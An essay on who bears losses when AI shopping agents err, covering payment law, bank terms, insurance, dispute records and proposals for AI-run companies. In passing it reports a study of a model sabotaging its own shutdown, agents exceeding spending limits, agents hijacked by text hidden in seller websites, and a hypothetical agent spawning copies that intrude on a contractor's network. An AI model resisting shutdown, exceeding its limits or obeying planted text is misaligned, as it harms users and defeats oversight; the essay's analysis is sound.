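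The user's share depends on how quickly she reports the theft. She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she ignores a theft on her bank statement for more than 60 days, she may have to bear all later losses until she reports it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, gives the example of a woman whose card is stolen on Monday and who reports it on Friday. She owes $500 if the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but only $150 if the two amounts are reversed. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't increase her share.

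If an agent overspends, the user seems likely to bear the loss, because she gave it access. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets a relative or colleague use her card is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. A $5,000 limit set in advance doesn't seem to count as such a notice, because the agent can still spend up to the limit.

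Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* raises the question of whether an AI agent counts. The user gains little if it doesn't, because a payment is unauthorized only if a person started it. She probably bears the loss whether a court treats the agent as her tool, which means she started the payment herself, or treats the provider as the person who paid, since she gave the provider access. She could argue that she never handed over her card because the card network issued a token directly to the agent, but this is untested, and she did add the card to the wallet.

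A payment made by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. The CFPB's guidance treats a payment as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. This would probably cover a hotel that tricked the agent into revealing the card number and then used it. But if the hidden text only makes the agent book a suite, the hotel never obtains anything it could use to start a payment. This resembles a scam that persuades a customer to send money herself, and banks generally treat such payments as authorized.

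Regulation E provides no remedy when an agent books the wrong weekend. It lets customers dispute errors in the payment, such as a wrong amount, but not purchases they regret. It also doesn't protect business accounts, so a firm whose agent buys toner that doesn't fit must rely on its agreement with the bank and on commercial law.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and the limit doesn't rise if the holder reports late. Whether a use is unauthorized depends on apparent authority as well as actual authority, so a signed $5,000 limit that the hotel had read might help the user. But an official comment on Regulation Z makes cardholders pay when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority given, much as under Regulation E. A court would have to decide whether a limit the seller had seen changes this.

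Credit card users can also dispute charges for goods and services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They usually have to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first bill that shows the charge. In some cases they can refuse to pay the issuer for the same reasons they could refuse to pay the seller. This could help a user if hidden text deceived her agent. But she must first try to settle the matter with the seller, and for most sellers the purchase must exceed $50 and take place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.

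These rights don't help with the holiday, because the airline and hotel delivered what they agreed to. The user may be able to get her money back for the flights if she notices the mistake quickly. US airlines have long had to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, if they book directly at least a week before departure.

Banks sometimes misapply the existing liability limits even when no AI agent is involved. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists this among the common violations that bank examiners find.

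### Chargebacks

Visa and Mastercard go further than the law requires. They generally promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorized purchases, and they allow chargebacks on debit cards as well as credit cards when goods don't arrive or don't match their description.

A chargeback also determines who pays after the customer is refunded. When a thief uses a card online, the shop usually bears the loss. If the bank confirmed the cardholder's identity through the card networks' 3-D Secure check, the bank normally bears it.

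Each chargeback needs a reason from the network's list. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce*, from a company that sells help with disputes, points out that the list wasn't designed for purchases that customers authorized and sellers fulfilled correctly. A user who falsely claims she never authorized the flights might get her money back, but an airline that did nothing wrong would probably lose the fare. If many users did this, sellers would have a good reason to block agents.

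### European rules

European payment law offers similar protection against theft. The customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. She bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, she bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

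The rules are less clear when the agent overspends. A payment is authorized if the customer consented in the way she agreed with her bank, and a bank could argue that she did so by giving the agent her login. She can claim back a payment within eight weeks if the shop collected it under an agreement that didn't state the exact amount and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help her if the agent's regular supplier charges twice the usual price, but not if the agent buys the wrong product at the normal price.

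Consumers in the European Union have a better remedy when an agent uses bad judgment, at least when it buys goods. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they could return a lamp that an agent chose badly, though they may have to pay for the return. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, so the holiday would be no easier to undo than in the United States.

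The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not money spent on the wrong thing. Someone whose agent ordered toner that leaked and ruined her home printer might have a claim for the printer if she could show that the agent was defective. She would have no claim under the directive if the toner just didn't fit. US product liability law also usually excludes purely financial losses.

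The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each case. The chargeback column shows whether the loss would then pass to the shop.

| What went wrong | US debit card | US credit card | Chargeback | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent | Bank, apart from $50 or more depending on when the user reports it | Bank, apart from up to $50 | Shop usually pays, unless the bank confirmed the cardholder's identity | Bank, apart from up to €50 |
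| A seller's text hijacks it | No clear rule | No clear rule, but the user may be able to refuse payment | No clear rule | No clear rule |
| It exceeds its limits | Probably the user | Probably the user, but no clear rule if the seller saw the limit | No clear rule | No clear rule |
| It stays within its limits but judges badly | User | User | None if the seller delivered the order correctly | User, who can return most goods within 14 days |

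### Banks shift the risk to customers

US banks have started to write terms that address the unclear cases. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* summarises terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, under which requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which cites Wired, customers are liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether an instruction is within the customer's limits.

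Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that banks are telling customers they won't be covered if an agent gets hacked. Such terms can't override Regulation E, which limits how much a customer can be made to pay for an unauthorized payment. They matter mostly for payments that may not count as unauthorized, such as those made by a hijacked or overspending agent. Customers who read the terms may also not realise that they still have rights after a theft.

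Other banks prefer to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorizes. Banks also have a commercial reason, because agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

Regulators have been slow to say who bears the loss. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Kaitlin Asrow, the regulator's acting head, said it wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads. Federal banking agencies, by contrast, spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*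 (Pape, 2026). On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers in the field expect lawsuits.

### Whether providers should pay

At The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The Clearing House is a payments company owned by large banks. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, also wants AI developers to take responsibility, The Korea Daily reports. His position would save banks money, though it may still be right.

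Today a user would have to rely mainly on her contract with the provider, and these contracts tend to protect the provider. OpenAI's US terms, for example, have limited its liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is more.

Regulation E may also make some AI providers liable. A payment company can fall under the regulation without holding the customer's account if it issues its own means of access, such as an app login, and has no agreement with the bank about such transfers (Oklahoma Bankers Association, 2022). An AI provider whose agent pays from bank accounts without the banks' consent might meet this test. It would then owe refunds for thefts, but probably not for the agent's overspending, because the customer had given the agent access.

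Providers could reply that users give vague instructions. Someone who asks on a Sunday for a trip "next weekend" could mean either of two weekends. This defence is reasonable when an agent books the wrong weekend, but poor when it spends $6,000 on a $5,000 budget. The attorney's proposal covers only agents that exceed their instructions, so it would clearly apply to the overspending, but would apply to the wrong weekend only if the user had given the dates.

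They could also say that some users who regret a purchase would falsely claim to have wanted something else. Shops and banks already face this problem with chargebacks and deal with it by asking for evidence. A provider usually has more evidence than they do, because it has the conversation in which the user gave her instructions.

Sometimes another company, such as a hotel that hid text on its website, is more to blame. The provider could still refund the user first and then recover the money from the hotel, much as a bank refunds a cardholder and takes the money back from the seller's side. The provider would probably find the hidden text more easily than a single user would, because it can compare complaints from thousands of customers.

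Some agents have no obvious provider to hold liable. A programmer may run a free model on her own computer and write the rest of the agent herself. Making her pay for its mistakes seems fair, because she set up the agent and chose its safeguards. But a rule aimed at providers would need to distinguish her from someone who installs a finished agent that a company gives away.

Providers may also object that they don't earn enough from purchases to cover the losses. OpenAI, for example, currently takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. How serious this problem is depends on how often agents make mistakes and how much it costs providers to prevent them.

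### The cheapest way to prevent a mistake

Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents and called that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an $800 mistake on each purchase, for an average loss of $16. The user can check the order before it goes through, which takes a minute of her time, worth $1, and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Or the provider can have a second model compare the order with her instructions, which costs $0.05 and cuts the chance to 0.4%.

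In the last row of the table, the user's and the provider's checks are assumed to be independent. The user catches three quarters of the mistakes and the provider catches four fifths, so together they miss one in twenty.

| Who checks | Cost of checks | Chance of a mistake | Average loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2% | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| User | $1.00 | 0.5% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
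| Provider | $0.05 | 0.4% | $3.20 | $3.25 |
| Both | $1.05 | 0.1% | $0.80 | $1.85 |

If only one of them can check, it should be the provider. A provider that had to pay for mistakes would run its check and could add $3.25 to the price of each purchase to cover the cost. The user would be better off paying that than checking and bearing the remaining losses herself, which would cost her $5 in total. The $3.25 is also much less than Stripe's standard card fee on an $800 sale, which is $23.50, so under these assumptions providers could afford to pay for mistakes.

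But the cheapest result requires both checks, and a user who always gets her money back has no reason to check anything. After the provider's check, her own check would lower the chance of a mistake from 0.4% to 0.1%. It is worth her dollar only if she has at least $333 at stake, because

$1 / (0.004 − 0.001) ≈ $333.

The provider has reason to run its check if it would bear at least $12.50 of the loss, even if the user also checks. If the provider and user split an $800 loss equally, both would have reason to check. For a $30 lamp, checking wouldn't be worth the user's time, so the agent shouldn't ask her to, and the provider could bear the whole loss.

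The figures are invented, and the two checks may not be independent. If the user would mostly catch the same mistakes as the provider's model, her check adds little. Her check is worth $1 on an $800 purchase only if it lowers the remaining chance of a mistake by at least 0.125 percentage points. It probably adds a good deal when the agent picks the wrong weekend, because she knows which weekend she meant and can see the mistake at a glance.

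Who can prevent a loss most cheaply also depends on what went wrong. If an agent overspends, it is probably the company that holds the payment details, since ordinary software can check a $6,000 charge against a $5,000 limit at almost no cost. If a hotel hijacks the agent by hiding instructions in its website, it is the hotel, which could have left them out. But a dishonest hotel may disappear or refuse to pay, so the law also needs a second party to hold liable. That could be the agent's provider, which can test the agent against hidden text before releasing it.

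Users and providers could agree on the cheapest arrangement themselves if users could see what they were paying for. A user who had to bear all the losses would want to pay the provider $0.05 for a check that saves her $12.80, but she can't see whether the provider runs the check or how well it works. A provider that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to run it even if she can't verify that it does.

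### How card networks got shops to accept chips

The card industry has already used liability to change how companies behave. For years, criminals in the United States made counterfeit cards by copying the data on magnetic stripes. Chips are much harder to copy, but to use them, banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals. The issuing bank usually bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops, so a shop that paid for a new terminal mostly saved money for banks.

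On 1 October 2015 the networks changed the rule for most US shops. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the seller's side now bore the loss. The bank that issued the card still paid if the card had no chip or if both sides had adopted chips. Petrol stations got until April 2021 because replacing their pumps was expensive. Visa reported that by March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 87% at US shops that had upgraded.

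Card networks could do something similar for purchases by agents. If a seller didn't check the signed mandate and accepted an order that broke its limits, the seller would bear the loss. If the seller asked for a mandate and the agent's provider didn't send one, the provider would bear the loss. If the payment company ignored the limits, it would pay. A company could avoid the loss by adopting the check, and disputes would be fairly easy to settle because software records whether a check took place.

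The networks could impose the chip rule because they already had contracts with banks, and the sellers' banks could pass the costs on to shops. AI providers aren't automatically part of these contracts, although a provider that wants tokens for its wallet may have to accept the networks' conditions. The chip rule was also easier to apply because anyone could see whether a terminal read chips. A similar rule would do little about bad judgment, since no device or signature would have stopped the agent from choosing the wrong weekend.

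When payment cards got chips, criminals switched to using stolen card numbers online. Similarly, if companies started reliably checking that agents' purchases stay within their mandates, dishonest sellers would have more reason to manipulate agents into buying poor products that the mandates allow.

### Insurance

Wagman points out that companies can price and insure a risk once it is clear who bears it. With the invented figures, a provider that checks every order would lose $3.20 on an average $800 purchase, so an insurer could cover the losses for a little over 0.4% of the price.

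Agents' mistakes aren't independent. A provider that handles 100,000 such purchases a day would expect to lose $320,000 a day. If a faulty update raised the chance of a mistake from 0.4% to 10%, its expected loss would rise to $8 million a day. Car insurers face less of this risk, because one driver's crash doesn't make thousands of others more likely. An insurer could limit how much it pays for losses from a single update, require the provider to introduce updates gradually, or stop covering purchases until the provider has fixed the fault.

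AI insurance already exists, mainly for companies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Around the same time, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that would end cover for nearly all claims involving AI under some business policies. If a firm lets agents buy supplies, its ordinary insurance may therefore not cover their mistakes.

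Individual shoppers could get simpler protection if providers refunded mistakes up to $1,000 as part of a subscription, as some credit cards do for purchases that break soon after they are bought. Providers with better agents could offer more generous refunds, so users could judge an agent's quality better from its refund policy than from its advertising. Providers would still need a way to reject false claims.

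### The records a dispute needs

A bank can see how much an agent spent but not what the customer told it to buy. In US court cases about unauthorized electronic payments, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the payment, so not having those instructions is a problem for the bank as well as the customer.

A signed mandate would help show whether the agent exceeded its limits. To find out why it booked the wrong weekend, an investigator would also need the user's original request, any questions the agent asked, her answers, the options it considered, and the version of the model it used. If she suspects hidden text, the record must include the page as the agent saw it, because the seller can change the page later or show people a different one. Running the model again proves little, because the same input can lead to a different choice.

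Dock's *Liability in Agentic Commerce*, from a company that sells digital identity products, notes that an agent may act days or weeks after it receives an instruction. Someone therefore has to keep the instruction until the purchase, and it would make sense to do so for as long as the customer can complain. Card networks often allow about 120 days for a dispute, and European customers have 13 months to report an unauthorized payment. Keeping the full record that long creates a privacy risk, since a holiday booking may include passport details and children's names. The user's device could keep the full record while the provider stores only a hash, which would reveal any change to the record but not its contents.

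The agent's provider usually controls the records of a disputed purchase, which puts the user at a disadvantage if she blames the provider. A rule could presume that the user is right if the provider can't produce the records. This would give the provider a reason to keep good records, but a user who could delete them could abuse the rule.

Even a complete record would be too expensive to study in most disputes. An expert who spent a day going through the logs of an $800 purchase could easily charge more than $800. Banks would need software that compares the amount charged with the limit and the dates booked with the dates requested. The agent's notes on why it chose one hotel over another would be less useful, because a model's explanation of a choice doesn't always reflect how it made that choice.

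## Whether the agent itself can be held accountable

A user, a shop, a bank or a provider can pay for an agent's mistake, but the agent can't, because it owns nothing. Hadfield and Koh see two ways to assign liability for what agents do. Governments could require people to register every agent that makes contracts, and hold the registered person or company liable for everything it does. Or they could make the agent a legal person, as they did with companies, and let people sue it in its own name. The agent would then need assets under its own control that a court could seize.

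### Registering each agent to an owner

Registration would work rather like a car's number plate, which can be traced to the owner even if the driver has gone. Credentials that name an agent's principal could serve this purpose. It is less clear that the principal should be liable for everything the agent does.

*How to Count AIs* (March 2026) opens with a hypothetical case set in 2030. An AI app offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and she taps "yes". The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends out cheap sub-agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to her door because her home has been using a defence contractor's network. The sub-agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

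The user is the obvious person to register as the agent's owner, but she had no idea what her tap would lead to. Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even strict product liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, makes exceptions when customers use a product in unforeseeable ways. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to need new liability rules.

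Legislators could write a rule without such exceptions. Employers already pay for many wrongs their employees commit at work, including some that no manager could have predicted. But an employer selects, trains and supervises its staff, and a person who just taps "yes" does none of this. Under a strict rule, she would have good reason to avoid agents but little ability to make them safer.

### Thin and thick identity

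*How to Count AIs* defines "thin" identity as the link between an action and a responsible human, which registration supplies. "Thick" identity means sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

The article argues that the law will need to hold both owners and AI agents accountable. An owner may be abroad, dead or out of money, and even a rich owner who lives nearby can't check every decision, because checking would cost more than the agent saves. When a shop assistant attacks a customer, a court may hold the shop liable if its managers could have prevented the attack, but it also punishes the assistant, who could have chosen not to attack. The article proposes that the law should have the same option with AI agents.

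To punish an agent, a court has to know what counts as a single agent. The article illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes, or give her own savings to Betty before a court can take them, so the law should treat the twins as one agent.

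A thousand copies of a shopping agent would resemble the indifferent twins if each aimed to please its own user, and the devoted twins if all aimed to please users in general. The article cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when they were told that no other copy existed. They may treat a copy as a partial substitute for themselves, or they may just have reacted to more dramatic wording.

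### A company run by AI agents

The article's solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would be a legal person.

Suppose a man puts $20,000 into an A-corp that sells lamps. He enters his name in a public register and gives an AI manager the company's private key. The manager can use the key to sign contracts and to give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100 on packaging. The register lists the company's public keys and what each can be used to authorize, so a supplier can check an order in a fraction of a second. The supplier doesn't need to know the owner's name, but an investigator can find it.

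Anything signed with a valid permission counts as the company's act. The company can't argue that a sub-agent went beyond its job, because the law doesn't recognise the sub-agent. The owner normally loses no more than his $20,000. A court can still make him pay personally if he ordered the wrongdoing, left the company with too little money or mixed its money with his own.

This gives investigators thin identity, because they can trace every signed act to the register and from there to the owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. The manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share them. In the article's example, a manager trying to book a flight to Istanbul gets an offer of help from a copy whose instructions say Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy look up taxis to the airport, but not pay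 for anything. A manager that trusts the wrong agents will waste the company's money, and the company will close. The companies that remain should therefore behave as if they had a single set of goals, so courts would not have to determine how many agents each company contains.

The argument from survival is the weaker half. A company that cheats its customers but is rarely caught also survives, and its goals may be coherent. When a badly run company closes, its customers and suppliers may lose money too.

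*How to Count AIs* argues that too few people would adopt A-corps by choice. People can't always choose which agents affect them, as when an AI-driven car hits a pedestrian, and some buyers and sellers prefer to stay anonymous. The article proposes eventually requiring agents to act through A-corps when they take significant actions in public, and requiring businesses to check their credentials. A business that didn't check could share the liability.

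### Whether a fine deters software

Xu says that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it "in any meaningful way". *How to Count AIs* argues that a fine can still work on an agent that feels no pain, since even bacteria swim toward nutrients and away from toxins. A fine works if the agent pursues a goal, needs money to reach it and can tell that breaking the law puts the money at risk.

As evidence, the article offers an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties. This shows that models can take a stated penalty into account, but not how they behave when nobody mentions the penalty or when they have to guess the chance of getting caught.

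Suppose the lamp company could earn an extra $3,000 by lying about its lamps, with a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine. If the company could pay the full fine, its expected loss would be $5,000, and a manager that wants to maximise profit should tell the truth. But the company has only $20,000 to lose, so its expected loss is $2,000 and lying is more profitable.

An agent's goal may also be too short-lived for a fine to matter. If its only goal is to book a flight by Friday, it has no use for money on Saturday. The A-corp is a better target because it lasts, but its money belongs to the owner, who can take most of it out as profit. A fine on an A-corp is therefore largely a fine on its owner, with a limit on how much he can lose. The article suggests that owners might pay their agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's resources on their own goals. The agents would then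 have something to lose, but the company would be funding goals that the owner didn't choose and may not understand.

Fines matter so much for people partly because nobody can rewrite a person's motives. A provider can retrain a model, and the change reaches every copy it runs, although it can't be sure of the result. A fine on one lamp company doesn't change how the same model behaves at ten thousand others, unless their managers hear of it. This is a strong reason to put much of the pressure on providers.

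### Owners with a hundred small companies

A bigger danger is that owners would use such companies to avoid paying for harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them, each with very little money. Requiring minimum capital for each entity then does little good.

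Suppose an owner has $1 million and 100 agents, each selling a different kettle. Each kettle has a 0.2% chance of causing a fire that does $500,000 of damage. A $200 safety test would halve that chance. The last column of the table shows how much the test would save the owner on average.

| Number of companies | Assets of each | Victims of one fire receive | Saving from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
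| 1 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

Only the owner of the single company has a financial reason to pay for the test. Having ten companies is enough to remove that reason, even though each has $100,000.

People used companies with few assets to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi claimed that its owner had divided the business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. New York's highest court refused to make the owner pay personally just because the companies had so little, and said that raising the insurance minimum was a job for the legislature.

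*How to Count AIs* predicts that registration and capital costs will discourage splitting, and notes that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a business that consists of software and a bank balance is much easier to split than AT&T, which has staff and equipment that are expensive to divide.

Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. A court could usually reverse a transfer of money from a company facing a lawsuit to a new company. But if the company copied its software, customer list and methods to the new one, it would still have the originals, so a court might find nothing to reverse.

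### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance is harder than a capital requirement to avoid by splitting a business into small companies, if the law sets the cover by the harm an agent can do rather than the company's size. If every kettle seller needed $500,000 of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $1,000 on each untested kettle and $500 on each tested one. The insurer could therefore offer a discount of nearly $500 for a test that costs $200, and even the owner of a hundred tiny companies would pay for the test to get the discount.

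Like other AI insurance, compulsory cover would still be vulnerable to a single faulty update causing losses everywhere at once. If an update led all 100 agents to approve dangerous kettles, the damage could reach $50 million. Because agents can share defects in this way, Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, yet under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

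Legislators could make the developer and the seller jointly liable. A victim could then collect the full amount from either, and the two would divide it. The developer would have a reason to test updates properly and to charge more for risky uses. The rule suits developers that sell access to a model better than those that give the model away, because selling access lets a developer see how customers use the model and block them if necessary.

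Courts could also treat all of one owner's companies as a single business, so that the victims of a fire could claim against the whole $1 million. Courts would need to know who owned each company, which is a good argument for the public register. An owner could still avoid this by putting companies in the names of willing friends.

### Responsibility that nobody takes

Air Canada apparently argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The argument failed, but it might be more persuasive if the chatbot were a legal person. A customer with a complaint could then face an A-corp with no money, an owner who says he left everything to the agents, and a provider that says the owner configured them.

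*How to Count AIs* would keep owners and developers liable for their own carelessness, so the A-corp would be one more party to sue. Under contracts, however, sellers would normally lose their claim against the agent's owner. Today, when a shopper's agent orders a lamp, the shopper usually owes the full price, even if she was careful. If her A-corp ordered it, the shop could normally collect only from the A-corp. The article accepts limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, and says legislators could remove it later.

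In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that human-like rights require consciousness. This is a reason not to give AI systems rights for their own sake, but it isn't an argument against A-corps, because companies aren't conscious either. Hoel and Aguirre also examine companies run by machines, and their recommendations include keeping natural persons in control.

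Having its own company could also help a badly designed agent gather resources while it behaves well, then use them to do harm. *How to Count AIs* answers that such an agent would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least find and confiscate what an A-corp owns. That is a fair answer for gradual wrongdoing, but confiscation gives little protection against a single sudden act that does more damage than the company could pay for.

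### Companies that software may already be able to run

Some legal scholars think American law already allows a company with no human in charge. A Delaware corporation can't easily become one, because its directors must be natural persons. A limited liability company (LLC) needs no board of directors, and its members can write most of its rules themselves. Shawn Bayern has argued since the mid-2010s that someone could form an LLC, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its only member. Under model legislation, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern answers that the agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other.

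A judge might well refuse to accept this. Even if it works, it is nearly the opposite of an A-corp, because it is meant to leave no owner. *How to Count AIs* notes that Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly to criminals, and feared they would move to whichever place regulated them least.

Wyoming and Tennessee have moved partly towards legal personhood for software by recognising decentralised autonomous organisations, groups whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain. In both states the legal person is the organisation, not the software.

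Delaware may go further by creating an "Artificial Intelligence Company" through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, inside a supervised trial (Stan, *Delaware AIC*, 2026). The business would need only one human, according to Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (2026). James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The plan was still only a proposal in mid-November, and Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, sees a big open question about transparency. President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a similar bill in May (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026).

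### State laws against AI personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or passed laws against recognizing AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. The count includes North Dakota, but lawmakers there removed the ban from the bill before passing it (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

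| State | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Nobody may grant personhood to AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Courts and lawmakers may neither grant nor recognise it |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code excludes AI, software and machines |
| Ohio | Bill introduced in 2025 | Would also stop AI from managing companies or owning property |
| Oklahoma | Bill passed by the House in March 2026 | Would ban AI personhood but spare legal entities recognised before November 2026 |

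Commerce was not the sponsors' main concern. Liebman reports that Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Tennessee's sponsors did mention companies that had appointed AI chief executives, along with chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

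Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) denies AI legal personhood, which it defines as legal rights and obligations. The law was meant to keep machines from gaining rights, but it apparently also means that a Utah court can't order an AI agent itself to pay damages, just as it can't recognise the agent's property.

Utah's list of things that can't be legal persons doesn't include companies, so the law probably doesn't stop a company from letting AI agents run it. The company, not the agents, would have the rights and obligations. Ohio's bill would prevent this arrangement by banning AI managers. The Oklahoma bill, as BillTrack50 summarises it, protects only entities that the law already recognises, so a new kind of AI company might not be protected. Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies operated through AI.

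The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, is challenging Utah's law as an unconstitutional limit on judges. Legislatures can repeal such laws, although The Regulatory Review complains that they settle the question permanently. For now, a company that operates across the country would have to deal with states that disagree about its legal status.

### Records of past conduct

Much trade relies on reputation more than on courts. Suppose an agent makes $5 of profit on each lamp it sells, and could make an extra $35 by taking a customer's money and not sending the lamp. If every future buyer sees a record of the cheating and stays away, cheating pays only if the agent expects fewer than seven more sales. Hadfield and Koh cite research showing that such records can sustain cooperation between traders who never meet twice.

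Xu proposes that agents without assets could use their reputation as security for a loan, and that anyone who caught an agent misbehaving could attach a lasting mark to its record. Each agent would have separate records for different kinds of work, since an agent that checks code well may write badly. Blockchain developers are already building registries of agents' reputations, which Gong treats as part of the infrastructure agents need.

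If an agent can erase half of its bad reports, honesty is profitable only if it expects to make at least fourteen more sales. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Harry Pei's result that when traders can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a long time but sometimes survives among those who stay for a medium time. An agent that expects to stay longer gains more from a good record, but it also has more reason to erase bad reports.

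An agent that can take a new name, as Web Bot Auth allows, can escape its record without erasing it. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers or by asking each for a $35 deposit, but both measures burden honest newcomers because of the dishonest ones. Xu's loans have the same weakness, because a borrower can default and start again under a new name.

Permanent records can also cause problems. An agent that once broke a contract by accident might never work again. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which buyers concentrate on the few sellers with long good records, so better newcomers never get a chance. Deleting reports after a few years would help with both problems, as long as the agent couldn't choose which ones.

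Hadfield and Koh also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records. A fraudster could buy a record with a thousand good reviews and cheat everyone who relied on it. But an agent about to shut down has no future sales to protect, and being able to sell a clean record would give its owner a reason to keep it honest until the end. The economist Steven Tadelis made a similar argument about companies that sell their names.

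An A-corp would have to publicly register a change of owner, so buyers could give less weight to its track record if it had just been sold. But the owner could also replace the company's model overnight without selling anything. The company would keep its name and reviews, but a different model would be making its decisions.
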